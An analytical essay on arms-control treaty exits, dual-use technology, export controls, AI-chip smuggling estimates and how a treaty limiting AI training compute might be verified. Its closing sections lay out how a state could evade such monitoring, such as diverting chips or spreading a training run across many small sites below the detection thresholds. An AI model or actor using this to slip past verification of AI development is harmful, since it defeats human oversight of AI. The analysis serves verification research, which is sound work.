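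The six treaties between Washington and Moscow on nuclear arms and missile defences show how much a count of violations can miss. Russia clearly broke the central limit of one, the INF Treaty. All six have ended, and three (ABM, INF and New START) ended without a replacement. The six were in force for between five and 31 years, with a median of 15.

### What exit clauses require

Most modern arms-control treaties have similar withdrawal terms. Under Article X of the NPT, a member may withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty have jeopardised its "supreme interests". It must explain those events and give three months' notice to the other members and the Security Council. The state judges its own interests, and no court or committee can reject its reasons.

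The notice period for withdrawal is three months in the NPT, the BWC and New START, six months in the ABM, INF and landmine treaties, and two years in the Washington Naval Treaty. Two years was a useful warning because a battleship took about four years to build. Three months is much less useful against a state that has prepared to build a bomb while still a member of the NPT.

North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in March 1993, then suspended the notice the day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it revived the notice and declared that its withdrawal would take effect the next day. NPT members have never agreed on whether the withdrawal was valid. Ford recounts in *Deterring or Dissuading NPT Withdrawal* that officials at NPT conferences kept North Korea's name plate behind the chair's desk, so that they neither displayed it nor threw it away.

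The landmine ban has a stricter rule. If a departing state is at war when its six-month notice period ends, the treaty binds it until the war is over. This keeps states from dropping the ban when mines look most useful. It also left Ukraine with no lawful way out, which helps explain why it declared the treaty suspended in July 2025. Abramson (2026) reports in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* that the other members formally rejected the suspension that December. The rule gives a country that fears invasion a reason to leave while it is still at peace, and this may have hastened the five European exits.

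### Suspension and expiry

A state that suspends a treaty remains a party but stops carrying out some or all of its obligations. General treaty law allows this in response to another party's serious breach, and the United States used this justification when it suspended the INF Treaty during the six-month notice period for withdrawal. Russia also accused the United States of breaches when it suspended New START in 2023, but its main complaint was Western support for Ukraine, which the treaty did not cover. Suspension is tempting because it takes effect at once and is easy to reverse.

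Expiry requires even less of a government than withdrawal, which it has to announce and defend. A treaty with a fixed term ends unless the parties agree to extend it. New START had a ten-year term and could be extended once, by up to five years. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Trump offered a short extension in late 2020 if Russia accepted a warhead freeze and new verification measures, but Russia refused. President Joe Biden agreed to the full five years about two weeks after taking office, just before the deadline.

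The treaty had no provision for a second extension, and Washington declined Russia's offer to keep observing the limits. An American official, Thomas DiNanno, argued that a treaty with only one other nuclear power no longer suited the United States, which faced several, RFE/RL reported. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) described a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. The six months ended in August. In late September the Kremlin complained that talks should have begun "yesterday", according to *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (DeCamp, 2026).

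### The main exits

| Treaty | Who left, and when | Stated reason | Did the restricted weapons follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | Japan gave notice in December 1934; the treaty ended for everyone two years later | Japan wanted a fleet equal to the American and British ones | Yes: Japan began the *Yamato* in 1937 |
| ABM | United States: notice in December 2001, out in June 2002 | Missile threats from "rogue states" and terrorists | Yes: interceptors in Alaska from 2004 |
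| NPT | North Korea, January 2003 | American threats and IAEA pressure | Yes: first test in 2006 |
| INF | United States: notice in February 2019, out in August | Russia's 9M729 missile | Yes: an American test the same month, then deployment abroad in 2024 |
| Open Skies | United States, November 2020; Russia, December 2021 | Washington cited Russian limits on flights; Moscow feared that American allies would share their pictures | The treaty covered observation flights, not weapons |
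| CFE | Russia suspended it in 2007 and left in November 2023 | NATO's enlargement | Russia was already fighting in Ukraine |
| New START | Russia suspended it in February 2023; it expired on 5 February 2026 | Moscow cited Western aid to Ukraine; Washington wanted a better treaty | Unknown, since neither side can inspect the other |
| Cluster-munitions ban | Lithuania: notice in September 2024, out in March 2025 | The threat from Russia | No known purchase |
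| Landmine ban | Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, December 2025; Finland, January 2026; Poland, February 2026 | The threat from Russia | Finland, Lithuania and Poland planned to make mines |

After withdrawing, Japan, North Korea and the United States all built the weapons they had given up. A government seldom accepts the diplomatic damage of leaving a treaty unless it wants the weapon, so withdrawal is a better warning of rearmament than most technical violations. Withdrawal can also weaken other agreements. The day after the United States left the ABM Treaty, Russia abandoned START II, which would have cut both sides' warheads but had never taken effect.

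The landmine exits are too recent to have had much effect. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that at least 6,929 people were killed or injured in 2025, the most since 2020, and attributes the toll to new use, production and acquisition of mines. But only the three Baltic exits took effect that year, all in its last week. Landmine Monitor (2025) reports extensive recent use by Myanmar and Russia, which never joined the treaty.

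### Withdrawals per member and per treaty

The table counts formal withdrawals and leaves out suspensions and expiries. A membership is one state's participation in one treaty. The figures for the landmine and cluster-munitions bans date from just before states withdrew from them.

| Treaty | Memberships | Withdrawals | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | 191 | 1 | 0.5% |
| BWC | 190 | 0 | 0% |
| CWC | 193 | 0 | 0% |
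| Landmine ban | 166 | 5 | 3.0% |
| Cluster-munitions ban | 112 | 1 | 0.9% |
| **All five worldwide bans** | **852** | **7** | **0.8%** |
| CFE | 30 | 1 | 3% |
| Open Skies | 34 | 2 | 6% |
| Six treaties between Washington and Moscow | 12 | 2 | 17% |
| Washington Naval Treaty | 5 | 1 | 20% |

Three of the five worldwide bans have lost at least one member, but all five remain in force. The United States withdrew from two of the six treaties with Moscow, and both ended as soon as it left. The Open Skies Treaty still has 32 members, but it has lost most of its purpose without American and Russian flights.

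The contrast is sharper when withdrawals are counted per year of membership. The worldwide bans have had about 0.03 withdrawals per 100 member-years, over roughly 26,000 member-years. The six treaties between Washington and Moscow have had about one per 100, over about 208 member-years. That rate is some 35 times higher, but the ratio is very rough because the bilateral treaties have had only two withdrawals, both American. The landmine figure is also less solid than five cases would suggest. All five governments gave notice between 27 June and 20 August 2025, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025), and four of them had announced their intentions in a joint statement. They responded together to the same threat, so the five exits are closer to one event.

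The withdrawal rate for the worldwide bans is almost the same as the rate for treaties in general. Schmidt's *Damaged Relations* counted 74,255 ratifications of 2,579 multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2010, and 572 cases of a state leaving while others stayed, which is also 0.8%. *Principled and Pragmatic Exit*, which covers all publicly registered treaties from 1919 to 2019, identifies more than 4,800 withdrawals and finds that states leave security agreements less often than economic, labour or environmental ones. Some of the states that leave most often, such as Canada and Sweden, are also among the keenest participants in international cooperation, so frent withdrawal is evidently a poor sign of contempt for treaties.

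### What research finds about longevity

Budlong compared 29 arms-control agreements and classed those that had lasted more than 24 years as long-lasting. These tended to include a nuclear-armed state. They also tended to have a body for settling disputes or, more surprisingly, to lack verification. Seventeen of the 29 agreements had no verification. Agreements without it may last longer because intrusive inspections generate quarrels over technicalities.

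The data support little of this. All seven agreements that Budlong classed as short began in 1997 or later, so none could have passed the 24-year mark when the study appeared in 2021. The study therefore compares old agreements with new ones. Budlong also counted a treaty as still in force if a later one had replaced it, which hides some of the endings that a study of longevity should explain. She acknowledges both problems and suggests a hazard model, which estimates the risk that an agreement will end in each year and does not treat a young agreement as a failed one.

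Nyarko used this kind of method in *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* to study American agreements on all subjects, and found that those sent to the Senate as treaties outlasted those that presidents concluded on their own authority. Nyarko attributes the difference to the political cost of winning the Senate's consent. Presidents may also send the Senate the commitments they already expect to last, which would produce the same pattern. The Senate had approved both the ABM and INF treaties, but later presidents still withdrew from them.

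Of the European agreements that Lippert studied, some of the oldest still in force set limits for a single place. Examples are the Spitsbergen treaty of 1920 and the Montreux Convention of 1936 on the Turkish Straits.

### Does easy exit weaken a treaty?

A government that fears being trapped in a treaty may refuse to join. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (Peacock et al., 2020) cites the European Union's exit clause as an example. Countries about to join the union in 2004 campaigned for the clause, with British and Danish support, as a safeguard against future policies they might dislike. According to Opinio Juris' *In Praise of Treaty Denunciations* (2005), Helfer's broader study of why states leave, *Exiting Treaties* (2005), argues that departures can sometimes help the international legal system work.

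Suppose 60 states would join a treaty they could never leave and 90 would join one with an exit clause. If five of the 90 later leave, 85 remain, which is 25 more than under the stricter treaty. But if those five are the only states that want the weapon, the other 85 memberships do little to limit it.

Lawful withdrawal is open, so other governments can respond to it. But Russia's conduct under the INF Treaty suggests that an exit clause does little to prevent secret cheating between rivals. President Putin complained in 2007 that the treaty no longer served Russian interests, and Russia could have left on six months' notice. Instead, it began secretly testing a banned missile the next year. By cheating rather than leaving, Russia kept the United States bound not to build such missiles.

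Leaving a treaty also reduces a state's later cooperation with the remaining members. Schmidt compared how often treaty members and non-members ratified new agreements with a departing state, before and after it left. Over the next seven years, members ratified 7.9% fewer than they otherwise would have, while non-members did not react this way. After exits from security and economic treaties, cooperation on other subjects fell too. Part of the decline may reflect relations that were already worsening, though comparing the same groups before and after helps to allow for this. A loss of that size might make a government hesitate to leave over a minor grievance, but it would be unlikely to stop one that feared invasion.

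### Ford's proposals for the NPT

Pierre Goldschmidt, who led the IAEA's safeguards work when North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, wanted the Security Council to set rules before another state withdrew. Under his plan, inspectors would get wider powers in any state found in non-compliance, and safeguards on sensitive plants would continue after a state left. The Council would treat a notice of withdrawal as a threat to international peace, at least if the state had already violated its safeguards, which would let it impose binding penalties.

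Ford supports the aim but expects the Council to remain divided. In his view, Russia and China tolerate proliferation when it mainly troubles the United States and its allies. Many non-aligned countries regard the NPT as unfair because five members may keep their weapons, and they resist anything that makes it harder to leave. In 2009 the Council only encouraged suppliers to ask a withdrawing state to return their nuclear goods.

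He therefore proposes five steps that like-minded governments could take on their own:

- They would declare in advance that they will act against any withdrawal that threatens international peace.
- Their laws would impose automatic sanctions on a state that leaves after a violation, or whose departure they judge dangerous.
- Their alliances would agree to treat withdrawal by a violator or a hostile state as a threat to all members.
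- They would press for the Additional Protocol everywhere, and for safeguards that continue after withdrawal.
- They would sell nuclear technology only to buyers that accept the protocol and promise to return the goods if they leave.

Ford would not penalise every exit. If American protection collapsed and Poland, South Korea or Taiwan faced conquest, he thinks it would be wrong to insist that the country stay without nuclear weapons. He would rather strengthen American alliances so that no ally reaches that point. The exception is reasonable but would be hard to apply fairly. He would mostly be excusing American allies and punishing American adversaries, which would confirm the non-aligned countries' suspicions.

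The requirement to return equipment would also have done little to stop North Korea, which built its own plutonium reactor, or Iran, which got its first centrifuges from smugglers. Automatic sanctions would most hurt countries that trade heavily with the West, which are already the least likely to leave. Continued safeguards look more promising, because a state that left would have to break a separate agreement to expel the inspectors. A determined government could still do so, but it could no longer use Article X to expel them legally.

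## Dual-use technology and export controls

A state that leaves a treaty can rearm fastest if its civilian industry already makes most of what the weapon needs. Such dual-use technology also makes violations harder to define while the state is still a member. Chlorine, for example, is used to purify drinking water, but Syrian helicopters also dropped it on towns. The Chemical Weapons Convention can't ban chlorine itself, only its use or possession as a weapon, so whether a tank of chlorine breaks the treaty depends on what the owner intends to do with it.

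A technology's civilian uses make violations harder to detect. Nobody builds an underground missile silo for civilian reasons, so an inspector who finds one has strong evidence. A large fermenter is much weaker evidence, because vaccine makers use them too. If a vaccine maker and a weapons programme are equally likely to own one, finding it should not change the inspector's opinion about what the site is for.

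### Vaynman and Volpe's two dimensions

Almost every weapon has a civilian counterpart. States have nonetheless agreed to limit missiles and warships, but they have failed to limit modern drones. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, attribute this difference to two features of the technology.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on what the technology looks like, how much the development of its military and civilian versions overlaps, how armed forces deploy it, and how quickly someone could convert a civilian version. Battleships are easy to distinguish because merchant ships don't carry heavy guns and armour, but many military drones look like commercial ones.

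Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use a technology. It depends on how many uses the technology has and how much each additional unit costs. Integration is high for drones and low for nuclear technology, because nuclear technology is expensive and has few uses.

Inspectors have to look more closely when distinguishability is low, and if integration is also high, a close look exposes more secrets unrelated to the treaty. A team checking a factory for armed drones, for example, would also learn how the country makes its other drones. Coe and Vaynman saw this danger in inspections generally.

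Vaynman and Volpe tested these ideas on 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. Some technologies changed category over time, which makes 29 cases.

| Military and civilian versions | Uses | What they expect | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Few | The best prospects for agreement | 2 | Long-range rockets after 1970; satellites before 1970 |
| Hard to tell apart | Few | Agreement possible, with intrusive inspections | 6 | Nuclear technology; chemical weapons |
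| Easy to tell apart | Many | Agreement possible, with limited inspections or none | 16 | Warships; aircraft; artillery |
| Hard to tell apart | Many | A "dead zone" where agreements fail | 5 | Cyber weapons; modern drones; satellites after 1970 |

Rockets and satellites provide the best evidence, because each changed category while the same two governments were negotiating. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet missiles and space launchers used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans demanded inspections of both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles sat in underground silos, while space launchers had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits in 1972. Relations and spy satellites had also improved by then, but American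 intelligence analysts pointed to the visible differences between missiles and space launchers in a 1971 estimate, which supports Vaynman and Volpe's explanation.

Satellites became harder to distinguish from weapons. In the 1960s American analysts were confident they could tell a scientific satellite from an orbiting bomb, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit without requiring inspections. In the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union developed spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair or wreck it. Three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. The Soviets wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans could not work out how to prove it was harmless. Poor relations alone don't explain the failure, since the same governments signed the SALT II agreement on missiles in June 1979, while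 the satellite talks were stalled.

A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for a bomb, so the NPT needed inspectors. States could accept them because an inspector at a reactor learns little about tanks or aircraft. In 1967, West German officials worried that Moscow would use inspectors for industrial espionage, but the secrets they feared losing were about nuclear technology.

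### Cases that fit badly

The Biological Weapons Convention is the most awkward case for the theory. Vaynman and Volpe put biotechnology after 1953 in the dead zone, yet governments still concluded the convention. They count it as support anyway, on the grounds that a treaty nobody can verify is flawed. But the Outer Space Treaty has no verification either, and they count it as a success made possible by easy detection. If an unverified treaty can fit both the best category and the worst, the existence of a treaty is a weak test of the theory. Compliance would be a better test, and the Soviet biological programme, which violated the convention, would have helped their case, but they did not measure compliance.

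Vaynman and Volpe predict "modest prospects" for agreement on technologies that have few uses but whose military and civilian versions are hard to tell apart. The six cases in this group fit the prediction only loosely, since three of them (early rockets, early firearms and hypersonic vehicles) produced no agreement. Vaynman and Volpe treat the firearms and hypersonic cases as neutral because states had other reasons not to want limits. That may be right, but almost any result would be consistent with "modest prospects". The group also includes chemical technology, because armies use chemical weapons for few purposes, although the civilian chemical industry is enormous.

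The historical record of treaty violations covers only the technologies that states managed to regulate. It includes just one treaty on a technology that is widely used by both militaries and civilians and whose military and civilian versions look alike. That treaty is the Biological Weapons Convention, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme while party to it. A violation rate based on warship or missile treaties is therefore likely to be too low for this kind of technology.

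Vaynman and Volpe expect attempts to control military artificial intelligence to face "insurmountable challenges", because the difference between a military and a civilian system may lie deep in its software. They suggest regulating what states do with AI instead of what they possess. They did not test whether states could control the chips that AI runs on, because they left components such as microprocessors out of their data, reasoning that states have little to gain from mutual limits on them. This was the more cautious choice, since no agreement limits these components and including them would have made the theory look stronger.

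### CoCom and the Toshiba-Kongsberg sale

When rivals can't agree to limit a technology, one of them can refuse to sell it to the other. The state targeted by export controls has promised nothing, so the controls depend on promises among the suppliers. In 1949 the United States and its allies created the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep advanced technology from the Soviet bloc. CoCom lasted until 1994 and eventually had 17 members, including Japan, Australia and most of NATO. Delegates met in Paris to agree on lists of restricted goods, such as computers, telecommunications equipment and machine tools. The members never formalized CoCom in a treaty because some governments wanted to play down the embargo.

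In *Hard Then, Harder Now* (*Texas National Security Review*, 2025), Lind and Mastanduno judge that CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when its lists were short. Discipline weakened in the 1970s, as relations with Moscow improved and exceptions ran into the thousands each year. Under one exception, an American firm sold machines for making precision ball bearings, a sale that probably improved the guidance of Soviet missiles.

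The Soviet Union also stole technology it could not buy. By the early 1980s the KGB, its intelligence service, had about 1,000 agents worldwide working to obtain foreign technology. The US Defense Department calculated that this effort cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later.

The best-known breach came to light in 1987, when American analysts discovered that Soviet submarines had quieter, more advanced propellers than Soviet industry had made before. This made the submarines much harder for NATO to track. Investigators traced the propellers to computer-controlled milling machines at a Leningrad shipyard. Toshiba Machine, a Japanese firm, and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, had sold the equipment in the early 1980s, in violation of CoCom's rules.

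Toshiba had turned the Soviet buyers down until it learned that French firms were selling them similar machines. The French government later excused those sales partly by saying that CoCom "did not work very well". Kaplow describes the same pattern among treaty members.

Japan, Norway and France had promised their partners to prevent such sales, but failed. The Soviet Union broke no promise by buying the machines, because it had never agreed not to. A count of CoCom violations would therefore measure the reliability of America's allies, not whether the Soviet Union kept its agreements.

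Lind and Mastanduno conclude that partners complied unevenly even though conditions favoured cooperation. The members faced a common military threat, and trade with the Soviet bloc made up at most 10% of their total trade. They still quarrelled, as in the early 1980s, when Washington tried to stop a Soviet gas pipeline by applying its sanctions to European companies and European governments told the companies to ignore them.

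They expect worse compliance with today's controls on China, which is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan and can retaliate by withholding critical minerals. The supplier countries have no permanent body like CoCom, and each sets its own rules. A former American official told them that the Netherlands agreed to limit sales of chipmaking equipment only "under significant duress".

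The evidence on CoCom violations consists of individual episodes. Nobody has counted the sales that members refused, so a violation rate cannot be calculated. An embargo can still be useful when some goods get through. Lind and Mastanduno cite the economist Philip Hanson, who judged that CoCom probably delayed Soviet military development. They think the Soviet economy's inability to absorb foreign technology mattered more, and that China is much better at absorbing it.

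### The rules on AI chips

Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to export the most powerful AI chips, most of which come from the American company Nvidia, to China. In October 2023 it tightened the limits and extended the licence requirement to 43 more countries, because chips were reaching China through other countries. In April 2025 it restricted the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules, then allowed it again a few months later. In December 2025 it permitted sales of the more powerful H200. On 16 November 2026, after reports of smuggling through South-East Asia, it imposed licence requirements for shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline*.

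Selling an Nvidia H20 chip to China without a licence was legal in March 2025 but illegal in May. The amount of smuggling can therefore rise or fall because the rules change, even if buyers and sellers behave as before.

Chinese companies can also rent restricted chips in foreign data centres, which is generally legal. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing capacity. Chairing a hearing on the controls in December 2026, Senator Tim Scott listed remote access alongside smuggling as a way to "evade or outright violate" them (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Rented chips can train the same models as smuggled ones, but estimates of smuggling leave them out.

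### How many chips reach China

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives a median estimate of 140,000 AI chips smuggled into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The researchers ran simulations that repeatedly drew random values for uncertain quantities, such as the number of front companies and the size of their orders. They estimate that smuggled chips provided between 1% and 40% of the AI training capacity China acquired that year.

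Later estimates usually count "H100-equivalents". ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that this unit is a chip's peak speed divided by that of Nvidia's H100, so a newer chip can count as more than one. It doesn't account for memory and software, which also affect how useful a chip is.

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the AI research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s had been smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate corresponds to about 466,000 actual chips.

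The first method adds up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say smugglers diverted, which comes to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and corrects for false and undiscovered cases. Epoch AI's median assumptions are that 80% of what was reported is accurate and that outsiders detect 25% of smuggling. The simple correction for false and missed violations would give

282,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 900,000

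Epoch AI's own figure from this method is lower, about 530,000, because it also allows for missing chips that never reached China. The estimate depends most on the detection rate. The simple formula gives 282,000 at a rate of 80% and almost 2.3 million at 10%. The assumed 25% is based on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, because nobody has measured the rate for chips.

The second method multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells in a year. Reporters found between 70 and 100 sellers in 2024, some offering a few dozen chips and others thousands. This gives about 700,000 chips. The agreement between the methods is only mildly reassuring, because both use some of the same news reports. A ChinaTalk analyst's estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents is not independent either, because it builds on the CNAS model, as does part of Epoch AI's estimate.

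Customs records offer a separate check. According to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Such gaps can have innocent causes, because an importing country usually records the goods' country of origin, while the exporting country records their expected destination.

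Direct documentation covers far less. *Covert Compute* (2026), by the non-profit C4ADS, which investigates illicit trade, found 56 restricted chips in the purchase records of Chinese universities and research institutes over about six months, and 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million over three years. This evidence proves that the trade exists, but the figures are much too small to help choose between estimates of 300,000 and 1.6 million.

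### Prosecutions and Huang's testimony

Two cases account for about 90% of the alleged diversions in Epoch AI's list. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with smuggling. They allege that a front company received $2.5 billion worth of servers, and specifically that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025. The other case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. When Nvidia audited it in late 2025, about 50,000 were missing.

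Nvidia later said that it had identified "substantially" all of Megaspeed's chips. If so, the total on Epoch AI's list falls from 282,000 H100-equivalents to about 171,000. But Grunewald cites a report that a Megaspeed executive, Alice Huang, helped arrange the shipment of about 240,000 banned chips to China, though some may have been Megaspeed's own. Megaspeed denies smuggling. Few of the cases have ended in court. One ended in a plea deal over 1,776 chips diverted through a firm called Hao Global.

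On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips into China. He had long denied that this was happening, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He said he had learned in 2024 of the American investigation into Nvidia's customer Megaspeed. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips and had not knowingly broken the rules itself, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

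Huang's admission is good evidence that smuggling happens, because it hurt his company and contradicted his earlier statements. But he gave no total, so it doesn't narrow the estimates.

### Breaking a promise and evading an embargo

If Epoch AI's median estimate is right, about a third of China's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025 was smuggled. That share is not comparable to the 3.8% of NPT members that sought nuclear weapons, because it reflects lawbreaking by exporters and middlemen rather than a government breaking its commitments. China never agreed to the American controls, and reselling a restricted chip inside China is legal there.

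Private firms also do most of the known smuggling, usually for profit. One order worth about $50 million at the manufacturer's price sold for $103 million. An agreement would oblige the Chinese government to stop such firms, and its police and customs officers could do so. Smuggling might then fall a great deal. But a government that decided to cheat could also use its intelligence services, as the Soviet Union did, and might hide the trade better than private dealers do.

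The effect of chip smuggling also depends on quantity, since eight chips change almost nothing while 600,000 may matter a lot. A smuggling rate therefore has to measure how many chips were smuggled. Counting buyer countries would give a useless rate of one in one. Counting countries makes sense for nuclear weapons because a single weapon changes a country's position.

The 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents are about 33% of China's AI computing capacity and about 3% of the world's. Neither percentage measures how well the controls worked, because that depends on how many more chips China would have bought without them. As a hypothetical example, smuggling replaced 22% of what the controls blocked if China would have bought three million more, but 66% if it would have bought one million more.

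The smuggling record can still help estimate how much hardware might leak from a future control. Hundreds of thousands of chips probably got through in two years, even though the sellers risked prison. Most of the alleged volume passed through a few large buyers, so checking whether big customers still have their chips could catch more than searching parcels. However, large schemes may just be easier to discover. Partner governments can also help. Malaysia began requiring permits for American AI chips in 2025 under pressure from Washington, and in 2026 it intercepted falsely declared servers worth $12.2 million, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026).

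Light enforcement also contributed to the leakage in 2024 and 2025. CNAS estimated that smugglers made about $140 million from three reported cases, while the American export-control bureau had about $55 million a year for enforcement. A control would probably leak less if it had more inspectors and the buyer's government had agreed to it.

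## Estimating compliance with an agreement on AI chips

No treaty limits how much computing power a state may use to train AI, so an estimate has to start from a hypothetical one. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a suitable treaty, under which the United States and China would each declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation and let monitors follow it. The treaty would forbid undeclared runs above that amount.

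Suppose the limit is 10^27 arithmetic operations. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that a run of this size would occupy roughly 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for two years. A much longer run would make little sense, because somebody who started later with better chips and methods would finish first. The longest run worth starting, in years, is

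1 ÷ (ln *h* + ln *s* + ln *i*)

where *h*, *s* and *i* are the yearly growth factors of chip performance per dollar, the efficiency of algorithms, and spending. Under a strict treaty, Parshall assumes factors of 1.06, 1.5 and 1.03, which gives about two years. A violator with ten times as many chips would need only about ten weeks. The breakout time is therefore somewhere between ten weeks and two years, whereas past violations typically went nine years before a finding or an admission.

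### What inspectors would check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four checks. Inspectors would have to establish that each declared use of chips really happened, that it followed the rules, that the declared data centres did no undeclared work, and that no large group of chips was hidden elsewhere. A violator will try to evade whichever check is weakest. If three checks would each catch a violator 90% of the time and the fourth only 30%, the system's detection rate is about 30%.

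Chip production is the easiest place to start monitoring. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, count fewer than 20 factories that make the most advanced chips. Inspectors could record each chip as it left the factory and follow it to a data centre. There they would count chips by their unique identifiers, put cameras on the racks and watch the exits, much as American inspectors once watched the gate of the missile factory at Votkinsk.

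Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. One method is to repeat a random sample of the declared work on other chips and see whether the results match. That needs a data centre that both governments trust, and each would worry that the other had tampered with the hardware. A cruder method is to let chips communicate quickly only within small groups of, for example, 128. Training across many groups requires them to exchange large amounts of data, so slow connections between groups would hamper it. The chips could still answer users' questions, because that doesn't require groups to exchange much data.

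| What is checked | Method | How soon it could work |
|---|---|---|
| Production | Inspectors and cameras at factories | Uses existing techniques |
| Location | Registry, chip counts | Under a year |
| Location | Chips that report their own position | 2–4 years |
| Use | Limits on communication between groups of chips | Soon, with small changes to existing equipment |
| Use | Power and network readings that distinguish training from other work | Under 2 years, with temporary access to code |
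| Use | A secure processor beside each chip, in a tamper-proof case | 1–3 years |
| Use | Repeating declared work in a jointly trusted data centre | Possibly years |
| Use | New chips with much stronger built-in security | 2–5 years |
| All of these | Whistleblowers, interviews and spying | Now, with uncertain results |

The lead times are Scher and Thiergart's rough estimates, and most hold only if someone does the development work first. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still rates physical inspection as ready to use, but cites a judgement that the most demanding audits, including destructive hardware tests, are not yet feasible.

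Baker and colleagues group the methods for verifying compliance into six largely independent layers: security features in the chips, devices that read network traffic, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews, and national intelligence. If each layer had a 30% chance of catching a violation and they failed independently, the chance that at least one would catch it would be 88%. If any trick that defeated one layer defeated them all, the chance would be 30%. Nobody has tested the technical layers against a determined government, so the real chance could be near either figure.

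The three layers that rely on people are ready now, but their value depends on how many people know the secret. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model. If each had an independent 0.5% chance of revealing a secret in a given year, there would be a 76% chance that at least one would do so. With 30 people, the chance would be 14%. AI is taking over more of the work that such people do, so fewer people may need to know. A secret can also last for years when many people know it. The vast Soviet biological weapons programme had been violating the Biological Weapons Convention for 14 years before Vladimir Pasechnik defected.

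### Chips and fissile material

Proposals for an AI treaty often borrow from the IAEA's control of enriched uranium and plutonium. Chips are easier to control than fissile material while they are at the factory, but harder to control almost everywhere else.

| Feature | Fissile material | AI chips | Effect on violations | Effect on detection time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Producers | 31 countries had built a suitable plant by 2012 | Fewer than 20 advanced factories | Lowers | Shortens |
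| Visible facilities | Often hidden for years, but leaves telltale particles | Large sites show up from space; small ones look ordinary | Lowers for large sites, raises for small ones | Shortens for large sites, lengthens for small ones |
| Civilian demand | Power stations, which do not need weapons-grade material | Huge, and for the same chips | Raises | Lengthens |
| Existing stock | Mostly on the IAEA's books in non-nuclear NPT members | About 20 million chips, with no international register | Raises | Lengthens |
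| Divisibility | A bomb needs its material in one place | Many sites can share one training run | Raises | Lengthens |
| Ownership | Mostly governments and regulated utilities | Mostly private companies | Raises | Unclear |
| Amount needed | Roughly fixed by physics | Falls every year as algorithms improve | Raises | Lengthens |

The supply chain for AI chips is unusually narrow. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits, three firms make the fast memory, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory for frontier chips infeasible today. A state that wants to cheat will therefore probably divert chips instead of making them.

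Many chips that could be diverted already exist. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them. The forbidden run would take about 20,000 chips, or 0.1% of the total, so inspectors who located 99.9% of the world's chips could still miss enough for one run. The 660,000 H100-equivalents that smugglers are thought to have moved into China would be enough for 33 runs.

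Whether inspectors could find 20,000 hidden chips depends on how widely the violator spreads them. At a single site they would draw about 32 megawatts, and satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than roughly 10. But developers can now train one model across separate sites that exchange updates only occasionally. Scher and Thiergart think a government would accept a cost increase of about 30% to split a training run among 20 sites. At the extreme, the violator could put 16 chips at each of 1,250 sites, the largest group that could go unregistered under the draft treaty Parshall examines.

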